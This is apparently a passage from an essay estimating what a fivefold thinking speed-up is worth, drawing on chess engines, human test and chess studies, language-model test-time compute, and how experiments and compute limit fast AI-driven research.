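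The firm Artificial Analysis lists three separate measures of speed. Output speed is the number of tokens per second once an answer has begun, latency is the wait before it begins, and end-to-end response time covers the whole answer. In a July 2026 version of its *Comparison of Models*, Mercury 2 had the highest output speed, at 939 tokens a second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the shortest wait, at 0.35 seconds. Neither was among the four most capable models on the list. A weaker model's quick answer doesn't show that it thinks faster, because a stronger model might also answer quickly if a worse answer were good enough.

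### Time to finish the same task

A better way to measure the speed-up factor is to give both minds the same task, time how long each takes to do it to the same standard, and divide the longer time by the shorter. This accounts for wasted words, hidden thinking and the trade-off between speed and quality.

In chess, a computer's speed advantage over people depends on how it is measured. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at normal tournament speed. According to the discussion of Erdil's post, a chess program on an ordinary computer of the time needed orders of magnitude more time than the top human players to play at that level. Such programs examined tens of thousands of positions a second, while a grandmaster examines a few at most, yet their speed-up factor for play at world-champion level was well below 1.

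Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on the same work with and without Ultrafast mode. On a sample of tasks from GDPval, which tests professional work such as legal and financial documents, the model finished 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode at matching quality. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, it completed successful attempts 6.9 times faster. Cerebras sells the hardware and ran the tests, but these speedups are only about half the advertised 14 times.

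Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much other work limited the speed-up. If tokens came 14 times faster throughout, a 5.6-fold gain means that producing them took about 88% of the original time on the GDPval tasks. The other 12% went to things like running programs and opening files. After the speed-up, that work takes up nearly two-thirds of the remaining time, so even an infinitely fast model would finish only about nine times faster than the standard one. The limit would be higher if tokens came less than 14 times faster on average, which they may have.

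Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports a similar difference against a competitor's model. The fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 2,500 exam questions in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes and was about as accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 7 times as fast, although it produced tokens 11 times as fast. This comparison is less informative about pure speed because the models have different abilities and used different software.

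For complete tasks, the real speed-up between two versions of one model is close to k = 5, the figure for the researcher and the machine. OpenAI's researchers often used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The company reports that with Ultrafast mode, they can fit several rounds into a working day.

Comparing models with people is harder, because the model's work often isn't as good. The tasks in GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, took experts about seven hours on average. OpenAI estimated that the best models were about 100 times faster, or roughly four minutes per task. But this counted only the time the model was running, and graders rated the best model's work as equal to or better than the expert's on just under half the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a speed comparison still has to account for the quality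 of the work and the time spent on a task when the model isn't running.

Suppose a person needs 30 minutes to check each attempt, always judges it correctly, and asks the model to try again whenever it fails. If half the attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, the expected time is

(4 + 30) / 0.5 = 68 minutes

The person with the model is then about 6 times faster than the expert working alone, not 100 times. Making the model 5.6 times faster would cut the time only from 68 minutes to about 61. Raising its success rate to 90% at the original speed would cut the time to 38 minutes.

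## What extra thinking time does for chess players, test takers and language models

To an outside observer, a mind that thinks five times as fast (k = 5) performs like the same mind given five times as long to think. Researchers can therefore estimate the value of a speed-up by giving a player, a student or a program more time and measuring the improvement. Chess has the best records, because its players have used clocks for well over a century and a program can play thousands of games against a copy of itself that has half as long to think.

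### Deep Blue's speed and Kasparov's judgement

According to Halfhill (1997) in *Searching for Deep Blue*, IBM estimated that a player of Kasparov's strength considers about three moves a second, or 540 in the three minutes available for an average tournament move. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine they built averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match. At those rates, it examined roughly 42 million times as many positions as Kasparov, but it won by only 3.5 points to 2.5.

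Chess ratings put such differences on one scale, called Elo. A player rated D points above an opponent should on average score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a player an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) quotes the rule that the Deep Blue team used to plan its hardware: ten times the speed adds about 200 points. If the rule held over the whole range, Deep Blue's 42-million-fold speed advantage over Kasparov would be worth about 1,500 points. Kasparov was nearly as strong without that speed, so his better choice of moves to consider must have been worth something similar. The rule can't be exact over so wide a range, but it suggests how large a speed disadvantage good judgement can make up for.

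A year earlier, a version of Deep Blue that searched 50 to 100 million positions a second had lost to Kasparov by 4 points to 2. Halfhill credits the later win mainly to IBM's doubling of the machine's speed. But Campbell and colleagues had decided after the first match that the search was good enough, and they spent most of their time before the second working on how the machine judged positions. By the team's rule, doubling the speed adds about 60 rating points, whereas the two match scores imply an improvement of about 180. Six-game matches are too short to measure this reliably, but speed was probably not the whole explanation.

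Halfhill also argues that the people on IBM's team could have beaten Kasparov themselves if they had 380 years for each move, which is how long a person would need to look at as many positions as Deep Blue could in three minutes. Nobody can test this, but a correspondence match, in which players have days for each move, offers a small-scale example. Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, was the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. It then lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who was not a grandmaster. Campbell and colleagues thought it clear that Valvo had looked significantly further ahead than the machine.

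### What five times as long is worth

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* compares chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that ten times the computing power goes with 242 more rating points. At that rate, a program with k = 5 gains

242 × log10(5) ≈ 169 points

and should score about 73% against an otherwise identical program. The true figure may be lower, because programmers were also improving the software over those years.

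*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* keeps the software fixed and varies the thinking time. Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, played a copy of itself that had half as much time, and the match was repeated at successively halved times, for twelve halvings in all. Doubling the search from about 4,300 positions per move to 8,500 added 335 points, but doubling it from 8.7 million to 17.5 million added 14. Interpolating between these measurements gives an estimate of how many points k = 5 would add from three starting speeds.

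| Positions per move | With k = 5 | Rating before | Rating after | Expected score against the slower copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 21,500 | 1,903 | about 2,530 | 97% |
| 68,000 | 342,000 | 2,802 | about 3,050 | 81% |
| 3.5 million | 17.5 million | about 3,260 | 3,302 | 56% |

The same speed-up is nearly decisive in the first row and hardly noticeable in the last. The individual steps are noisy because some are based on only 100 games. The point where the gains shrink depends on the program. At four million positions per move, Houdini 3 still gained about 70 points per doubling, while Stockfish 8 gained 20 to 30.

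Newer programs use a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, then search ahead from those suggestions. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained one in two and a half days on eight GPUs. It had a rating of 1,658 without any search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The last tenfold increase added 137 points, or about 41 per doubling of searches.

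Alsakka (2026) found no such flattening in a similar program, which steadily gained about 55 points per doubling up to 12,800 searches. The two results are compatible because Braun's program gained 57 points per doubling between 1,000 and 10,000 searches, and slowed only beyond the range that Alsakka tested.

Extra thinking time also brings diminishing gains in games with hidden information. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested a program called Obscuro against copies of itself with half the time, in matches of 10,000 games. Doubling its time from a sixteenth of a second to an eighth gave it a score of 56.4%, a gain of about 45 rating points. Doubling it from two seconds to four gave it a score of 52.3%, a gain of about 16 points.

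The best programs may now gain almost nothing from extra speed at ordinary chess. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a post on a computer chess forum, wrote that top programs used to gain about 70 Elo points from doubled speed and now gain nearly zero. The claim is informal, but it continues the trend in the Stockfish figures. Draws are a likely reason. When neither side makes a losing mistake, a program that thinks for longer can find better moves and still only draw. Blass suggests that extra speed might still help in versions of chess that don't allow draws.

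### Studying beforehand or thinking at the board

A fast mind can use its extra thinking before a game, to train, or during it, to search for moves. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between the two in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search per move.

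At that rate, five times as much training replaces about 6.6 times as much search. A player with k = 5 can do five times as much of both in the same calendar time, so it should play as well as an ordinary player that thinks for about 33 times as long on each move. This is an example of the compounding that Sotala and others expect from speed, though it is far milder than steady doubling.

Jones also found that a player with twice the computing power of its opponent wins about two-thirds of the games. The result would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computing power and the highest number won. A player with k times as many draws would then win with probability k / (k + 1), the same formula as for the one-step race, which gives 83% for k = 5. Jones says the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, Hex players may be doing something close to generate and test,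 in which more computing power produces more candidate strategies.

### Grandmasters in a hurry

Having to hurry worsens human players' chess less than one might expect. In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared games between the same top grandmasters in classical chess, with about three minutes per move, and rapid chess, with less than 30 seconds. A computer counted blunders, usually moves at least one and a half pawns worse than the best one. Gobet reports in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that they found 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones.

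Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial difference. Gobet, a psychologist who studies expertise, replied that it was small, given that the players had less than a sixth of the time. They made 36.5% more blunders, which is one extra blunder in about 550 moves. Gobet argues that a player who relied mainly on search would have suffered more, whereas recognising familiar patterns takes little time. But he also points out that top players lose more often through a series of small errors, which the computer count leaves out, than through a blunder. The study therefore probably understates how much the extra time helped.

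Simultaneous exhibitions are a natural slowdown experiment, because one player must divide time among several opponents. Kasparov played such matches against national teams of four to eight players. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* analyses these matches and finds that a top grandmaster plays only slightly worse in them than in tournaments. Gobet puts Kasparov's median performance, with later matches included, at 2,682. His tournament rating was usually above 2,700, so he still played at grandmaster level with several times less thinking time per move.

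Blitz chess, with five minutes for the whole game, leaves even less time to search. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* argues that if fast recognition accounts for much of chess skill, the best blitz players should mostly be those with the highest overall ratings. The results supported this, with blitz performance accounting for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings.

More time doesn't easily turn a weaker player into a stronger one, either. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose work Gobet summarises, asked players to think aloud about positions. He concluded that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes, which is 180 times as long. Thinking longer does help weaker players, though. Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players up to five minutes on tactical problems and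 found that both experts and weaker players chose better moves than the ones they first thought of.

Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* reports that in professional chess tournaments, quick moves are on average better than moves players think about for longer. This doesn't show that extra thinking makes moves worse, because players choose when to think and are likely to think longer when they are in difficulty. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) therefore measures the complexity of each position by counting how many positions a chess program has to search to reach a fixed depth.

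A Silicon Canals article on the same research distinguishes how long someone chose to think from how long the clock allowed. A speed-up changes the time allowed. The article also describes an earlier study of about 200 million online moves, in which extra time did improve play, and masters sometimes gained more from it than less experienced players.

### Tests with and without a time limit

Psychologists distinguish between speed tests and power tests. A speed test has questions so easy that almost anyone could eventually answer them all, and the score is how many a person finishes in time. A power test has hard questions and no tight time limit, so the score depends on which ones the person can solve at all. Someone with k = 5 would score five times as high on a pure speed test but no higher on a pure power test.

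Most real tests measure a mixture of speed and reasoning ability. Wilhelm and Schulze (2002) gave people reasoning tests with and without a tight time limit, and also measured their speed on very simple mental tasks. Speed on the simple tasks was more closely related to scores on the timed reasoning tests than on the untimed ones. A time limit therefore makes a reasoning test partly a test of speed, and someone who does badly on it may reason better than the score suggests.

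If weaker solvers were mostly just slow, extra time should help them catch up. Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2004) tested this on the SAT, the US college entrance exam, by removing questions from some 30-minute sections. In one verbal section, cutting the questions from 35 to 23 raised the time for each from 51 seconds to 78. Verbal scores rose by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800, and mathematics scores by less than 30. Students with high scores tended to gain more than students with low ones, and those who scored 400 or below gained nothing.

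On this exam, extra time did not close the gap and may have widened it slightly. Another 27 seconds probably helps only students who know the method but haven't finished. The experiment is a limited guide to large speed-ups because it raised thinking time by only about half and used short questions. Given a week, a weak student might rediscover some of the methods, but a 30-minute section can't test that.

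### Slowing one player down

Chess players take turns, so a slow thinker loses only the chance to think more, but in a real-time game the opponent keeps moving. StarCraft II, in which players build bases and command armies, is the best-known real-time example in AI research and has prompted arguments over speed and skill. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar won five games in a row against a professional known as MaNa in December 2018. Critics said the matches were unfair. The next month MaNa beat a version that had to view the map in a more human way, but that result doesn't settle the argument, because he won by exploiting a blatant failure in how the program managed its units.

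A cleaner test would slow one player down and change nothing else. *Slowed ASI*, an online proposal for keeping superintelligent AI under control, treats total intelligence as the product of quality, speed and the number of agents, so that one could reduce speed while keeping quality the same. The formula is doubtful as a general rule because, taken literally, it implies that a fast enough dog could match a person. But the idea of changing speed alone is useful.

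In 2024, Leong tested how slower responses affect a language model's play in StarCraft, in an experiment listed in the *'AlphaStar' directory*, an online reading list. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, played against the game's easiest built-in opponent. It normally took about six seconds to respond, and Leong added delays without changing the model.

| Response time | Games won out of ten |
|---|---|
| Normal | 10 |
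| 2 times as long | 10 |
| 3 times as long | 9 |
| 4 times as long | 7 |
| 5 times as long | 2 |
| 6 times as long | 0 |

Halving the model's speed did not hurt its results, but at a fifth of its speed it lost nearly every game. Its written plans stayed sensible even in games it was losing, but by the time it ordered new troops, the enemy had already destroyed the buildings needed to produce them. The opponent's pace determined where this sharp threshold lay. Against a stronger opponent, the model won about half its games when the game paused for its answers and none when the game kept running.

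Ten games per setting is a small sample, and the model had never practised playing slowly. A slow player who knew about the handicap could build defences that work without orders and focus on long-term planning, so a delay probably need not hurt performance as much as it did in the experiment.

### Longer answers and more attempts

Language models also do better with more test-time compute, though the gains usually shrink as compute increases. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74% of problems on the AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, when it gave one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring method raised it to 93%.

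Extra attempts can help more when a computer can check them. Brown and colleagues (2024) had a language model try to fix real software bugs up to 250 times each. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs in a single attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts, an average gain of about five percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled. On problems without an automatic check, the usual ways of picking an answer, such as voting, stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though the number of problems with at least one right answer kept growing.

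Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*, had three reasoning models answer each of 400 AIME questions five times. Voting among the five answers raised the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1, from 85.0% to 89.2%. With an independent 85% chance of being right on every attempt at every question, the model would have reached 97% by voting. Much of the remaining error must come from questions that the model usually gets wrong, and repeated attempts help little with those.

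Choosing the shortest of the five answers worked almost as well as voting, at 89.0%, while the longest were right 78.2% of the time. As with chess moves, length is partly a sign of trouble. Harder questions can't explain the gap, since the answers compared were to the same question, but an attempt that has gone wrong may run on. Dinardi and colleagues found that even when two answers were both correct, the longer one usually contained a higher proportion of words such as "maybe" and "wait". This doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 would have done better with less time, because its short answers had ended on their own rather than being cut off.

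Developers train a base model, which has learned to predict text, to reason by rewarding answers that a computer can check. Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many tries at the same problems before and after this training, and counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded. The trained models did much better with one try, but the base models caught up and often solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made models better at picking lines of reasoning they could already produce, while somewhat reducing the variety of those lines.

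On this interpretation, the training works much like a speed-up. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of tries and the trained version solves it in half. The base model needs about 230 tries for a 90% chance of success, and the trained one needs four. Someone who saw one answer from each might think that only the trained model could solve the problem, but the base model can solve it too, given nearly 60 times as many tries.

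Many of the base models' successes might be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a try as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models at every number of tries on AIME problems. But guessing can't easily explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where a random program almost never passes the tests, and when they read some of the base models' successful answers to hard mathematics problems, they found sound reasoning.

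Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that the usual training was too short. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it reliably solved some puzzles that the base model never solved in any of its tries. This is better evidence that training can add an ability, although a model that fails 300 times in a row could still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each try. Yue and colleagues themselves found that a model could gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's written solutions. Similarly, people can learn from a book a method they might never have discovered.

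### What a flat curve means

If more time no longer improves a mind's results, extra speed can only deliver the same results sooner, as the second view holds. If more time still improves them, a faster mind will have better results by the same deadline. The value of k = 5 therefore depends on how much a mind at its normal speed would still gain from more time, and those gains can shrink for different reasons.

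Performance sometimes stops improving because it has reached the maximum the task allows. The best networks reached perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board, and more speed cannot improve on that. Current language models solve nearly every AIME problem at the first attempt, so that test can no longer show what more thinking would do for them. Such a plateau does not show whether more thinking would help on harder tasks.

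In other cases the thinker runs out of useful things to try, like Deutsch's machine that can't think about uranium. Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* gives a simpler example, a supercomputer that searches for the solution of x + 2 = 5 among the negative numbers. Its success rate will stay at zero however long it searches, unless it changes its method.

Braun also trained a small network with about a thirteenth of the larger one's parameters. With 100,000 searches per move, it had a rating of 2,873, roughly level with the larger network at 1,000, so it needed about 100 times as much search to make up for its weaker judgement. The last tenfold increase in search had added 176 points. If that rate continued, the small network would need about 140 times as many searches again to match the larger network's best result. The rate would probably fall, but chess is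 a finite game, and in principle any program that could search to the end of the game would play perfectly. Enough search could therefore close any gap between chess programs, though chess can still show how much search that takes in practice.

A sudden jump in performance after a certain amount of thinking would support the threshold view. Jones looked for such jumps in Hex, on the theory that they might mark the moment a network reached some key insight, but performance rose smoothly with computing power on every board size. Hex has very simple rules, and Jones mainly varied the amount of training, so this is only modest evidence against sudden insights elsewhere.

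A chess program whose strength rises smoothly with computing power can still overtake a particular opponent. If it goes from 200 rating points below a rival to 200 points above, its score against that rival rises from 24% to 76%. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, this 400-point gain requires about 45 times as much computing power. Five times as much is enough to raise a program's score against an evenly matched opponent from 50% to 73%.

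## Testing hypotheses: how far experiments hold a fast mind back

A chess program can evaluate a move by calculation alone, but a biologist who wants to know whether a drug works has to give it to somebody and wait. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, based his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, on this difference. He imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears in 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day.

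Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He quotes a forecast in which a highly intelligent AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, orders some from laboratories by email, and has the beginnings of nanotechnology two days later. Kelly objects that nobody can find out how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to run new experiments, which take days, months or years when they involve living things. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations run faster, but somebody must check a simulated cell against a real one, and the processes in a real cell take their usual time.

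Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, and hopes it will do so significantly. He denies only that discoveries will arrive as fast as the AI can think.

### What waiting does to a speed-up

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with part of this. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their book's online supplement, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72 minutes, so the trip is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would leave an hour in the shop, so by Amdahl's law no vehicle could make the trip more than three times faster.

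Suppose each round of a research project takes one week of thinking and three weeks of growing cells, and the project needs 30 rounds, one after another. A human researcher finishes in 120 weeks. A machine that thinks five times as fast finishes in 96 weeks, and one that thinks 10,000 times as fast finishes in 90 weeks and about half an hour. Growing the cells takes 90 weeks in every case, so faster thinking can never make the whole project go more than a third faster than it does for the human.

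That limit applies to a single project, but researchers can work on others while the cells grow. The human could run four projects at once and finish one round a week. The machine with k = 5 could run 16 and finish five rounds a week, if the laboratory had room for five times as many cultures. It would finish five times as many rounds as the human, but each round would take almost as long. A fast mind could therefore be very productive in a field with many separate questions and still take years over any question that needs a long series of experiments.

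### Ways round a slow experiment

The three weeks of waiting might be shortened. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that thinking can replace some experiments and shorten others, and they suggest several ways to do this.

A mind might notice that earlier observations already contain the answer. AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation, are one example, but protein folding, which Kelly's imagined AI solves in hours, is perhaps a better one. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, without a new experiment for each one. Kelly underestimated how much was left to find in existing data, but AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades.

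More thinking might also produce a faster test that is just as reliable, or a quick, unreliable one that a laboratory can run many times at once. Taking the majority result then removes most of the random errors, as it does with repeated calculations.

Another suggestion is to combine many tests, which takes less time but makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose exactly one of a thousand blood samples contains a virus. A technician could give each sample a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten pools, one for each digit, adding a drop of the sample to each pool whose digit is 1 in its number. The pools that test positive then show the number of the infected sample. These ten tests, all run at once, replace up to 999 separate ones. However, nine pools could give only 512 different results, too few to tell a thousand samples apart, so no amount of thought could reduce the number of tests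 to nine.

Researchers can also build better equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering a single bacterium with the genes to produce many drugs, instead of asking a laboratory to make them one by one. They also imagine a bacterium that takes instructions by radio and doesn't have to wait for slow humans. Finally, a designer could skip the test by building a device that works whichever of the ten most likely answers is right.

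How much thinking time these methods justify depends on the speed-up. In the cell example, avoiding one three-week experiment saves the machine with k = 5 fifteen weeks of subjective time. At k = 10,000, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use, it saves about 575 years. A mind that fast could spend centuries looking for a way to avoid each experiment and still save time, while a machine at k = 5 could spend only a few months. Kelly's argument is therefore weaker against extremely fast minds than the 90-week limit suggests. However, extra time helps only if a better test exists and the mind is capable of finding it.

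People thinking at ordinary speed already work to reduce such bottlenecks. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under budget, and mapped most of the genome in its last two years. If "most" means at least half, the final pace was at least 5.5 times the average of the first 11 years. Engineers can improve the machines that read DNA, but they have much less control over how long a patient takes to recover.

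*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, adds that people have often had everything they needed for an invention except the idea. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. The essay also suggests that a better thinker might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. That is plausible where people choose experiments badly, but it is an argument for intelligence more than for speed. To get around the slow metabolism of cells, the essay proposes building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes and run faster. Kelly had anticipated something like this, saying that models need checking against the real thing.

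### Einstein and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares give general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as their main historical example. They say eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, and that the delay blocked no real progress because careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right.

The figure of eight years is correct only if the count starts in 1911, when Einstein predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight. His theory was unfinished, and the prediction was half the right size. Two expeditions travelled to Russia to test it during the eclipse of August 1914. Russia interned the German astronomers because the First World War had just begun, and clouds hid the eclipse from the Americans. If either group had succeeded, it would have found twice the bending that Einstein then expected. He completed the theory in November 1915, and British astronomers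 photographed the decisive eclipse three and a half years later. Their two main results were about 13% above and 8% below his new prediction. The agreement was good, but Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to call it precise.

The evidence from before the eclipse was strong. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Newton's theory couldn't fully explain the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Einstein's finished equations accounted for the difference, 43 arcseconds a century, with no adjustable numbers. The theory took much longer to develop than to test. Einstein had the central idea in 1907 and spent much of the next eight years learning unfamiliar mathematics and working on equations he later gave up. Hardly any of this required a new experiment, so an Einstein who thought five times as fast (k = 5) might have finished in under two years.

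This makes general relativity a good but unusually favourable example of a discovery that needed thought more than data. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find extra particles that the theory of supersymmetry predicts, but it found none in its first ten years. Theorists had thought about these particles for decades and, as Kelly would have said, still needed the collider.

Engineers also built for two outcomes when they tested relativity. A test satellite launched in 1977 carried a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about three weeks, found that the clock ran fast by an amount within 1% of the prediction, and switched it on. Yudkowsky and Soares incorrectly describe GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Building for both outcomes took little extra effort because there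 were only two. A drug that has to work under ten different theories of a disease may not exist.

### When prediction runs out

Simulation can't replace experiments on every system. Sotala, whose 2016 paper discusses how errors build up in long forecasts, accepts that prediction has limits, and the clearest ones come from chaotic systems such as the weather. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, it takes

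T = d × log2(E / e)

days to grow from its starting size e to a size E that makes the forecast useless. Suppose errors double every two days and start at a hundredth of the size that ruins a forecast. The forecast is then useful for about 13 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would add less than a week.

The speed-up factor doesn't appear in this formula. A forecaster with k = 5 can produce the 13-day forecast in a fifth of the time, or use the time to run a more detailed model. But if the measurements limit the forecast, the forecaster still can't extend it to the fifteenth day.

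A fast mind can sometimes manage with shorter forecasts, though. Most people can balance a broom on one hand without predicting where it will be in a minute, because they see it tilt and correct it in time. They can't do this with a pencil, which falls over too quickly. The time a stick takes to fall grows with the square root of its length, so someone who reacted and moved five times as fast could balance a stick 25 times shorter, about five centimetres long instead of 1.2 metres. Controlling a system through quick reactions needs much less prediction than planning everything in advance, but the mind also needs hands or machines that move fast enough.

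### From proofs to patients

The value of a speed-up therefore varies greatly between fields. The table gives the usual cost and duration of a test in four of them.

| Field | Typical test | Time for one test | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with computer-checked proofs | A computer checks every step | Seconds to hours | Faster computers |
| Software | Run the program on test cases | Seconds to hours | Faster computers |
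| AI research | Train a model and measure it | Minutes to months | More chips, smaller models |
| Drug trials | Treat patients and follow them | Months to years | More volunteers, earlier signs of success |

In mathematics, a machine with k = 5 should get nearly the full benefit, since almost all of the work is thinking. Someone must write the proof in a formal language that a computer can check, but that is mental work too. The benefit in software is almost as large, although tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and finding out whether customers like a new feature may take weeks.

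People also work differently when tests are slow or expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that software engineers experiment constantly and fix whatever breaks, while the designers of space probes think for years and fit as many instruments as they can onto each probe. Fast minds would probably treat most laboratory experiments the way people treat space probes, because every experiment would seem slow to them.

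Drug trials show how little faster thinking can matter. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Designers who thought five times as fast (k = 5) would have saved about a day and a half.

Those 11 months were still far shorter than usual for a vaccine. Moderna recruited 30,000 volunteers for its final trial so that enough of them would catch the disease within a few months. But the two doses were four weeks apart, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second. Even a million volunteers could not have reduced that trial to much less than three months. For a drug meant to keep people alive for five more years, a direct test takes at least five years. Researchers can look at an earlier sign, such as whether a tumour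 shrinks, but they first have to establish that it predicts survival, which also takes years.

### Whether chips limit AI research

AI research falls between software and medicine, because testing an idea usually means training a model, which takes compute, the processing power of many chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, leaving 10% for the final training of its products. Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of chips would cap the gain from much faster thinkers.

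Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the best-known version of the objection, which borrows a formula from economics:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress in AI, K is the compute for experiments, and L is the amount of research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace compute. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes √(KL), and more labour always helps. When ρ is below zero, more labour cannot raise the pace past a maximum. The table shows the pace when compute stays fixed and every researcher becomes k times as fast, counting one researcher at k = 5 as five ordinary ones.

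| ρ | k = 5 | k = 10,000 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 times | 100 times | none |
| −0.2 | 2.1 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 2.0 times | 5.3 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The choice of ρ makes little difference at k = 5, where progress roughly doubles in every row, but at k = 10,000 the pace ranges from 2 to 100 times today's. The dispute is therefore mostly about very fast or very numerous researchers.

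Sceptics at the research group Epoch AI took a value of about −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. Forethought replies that such studies cover only small changes in the ratio of labour to capital, often about twofold, and don't measure the effect of workers thinking faster. Better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Forethought considers a value between −0.2 and 0 most likely. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, match the effect of using 100,000 times as much training compute.

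AI companies' spending gives mixed evidence on whether labour can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied data on four companies from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and labour can easily replace each other. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive relative to salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, labour seemed unable to replace them at all. They had only 27 data points and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training.

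How far experiments hold back a fast mind depends largely on whether researchers can learn enough from small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some innovations depend on scale, which could make fast progress difficult without ever-larger training runs, but calls the evidence shaky. Forethought points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over ten years, apparently without slowing progress in algorithms. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) adds that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Plentiful AI researchers could also find bugs before a run begins, stop runs once the result is clear, and work on methods that need little training.

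Training takes time as well as chips, and the largest models often take months. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, an unlimited series of runs takes only 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, the total is eight months. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make models more capable, and the runs may not keep getting shorter.

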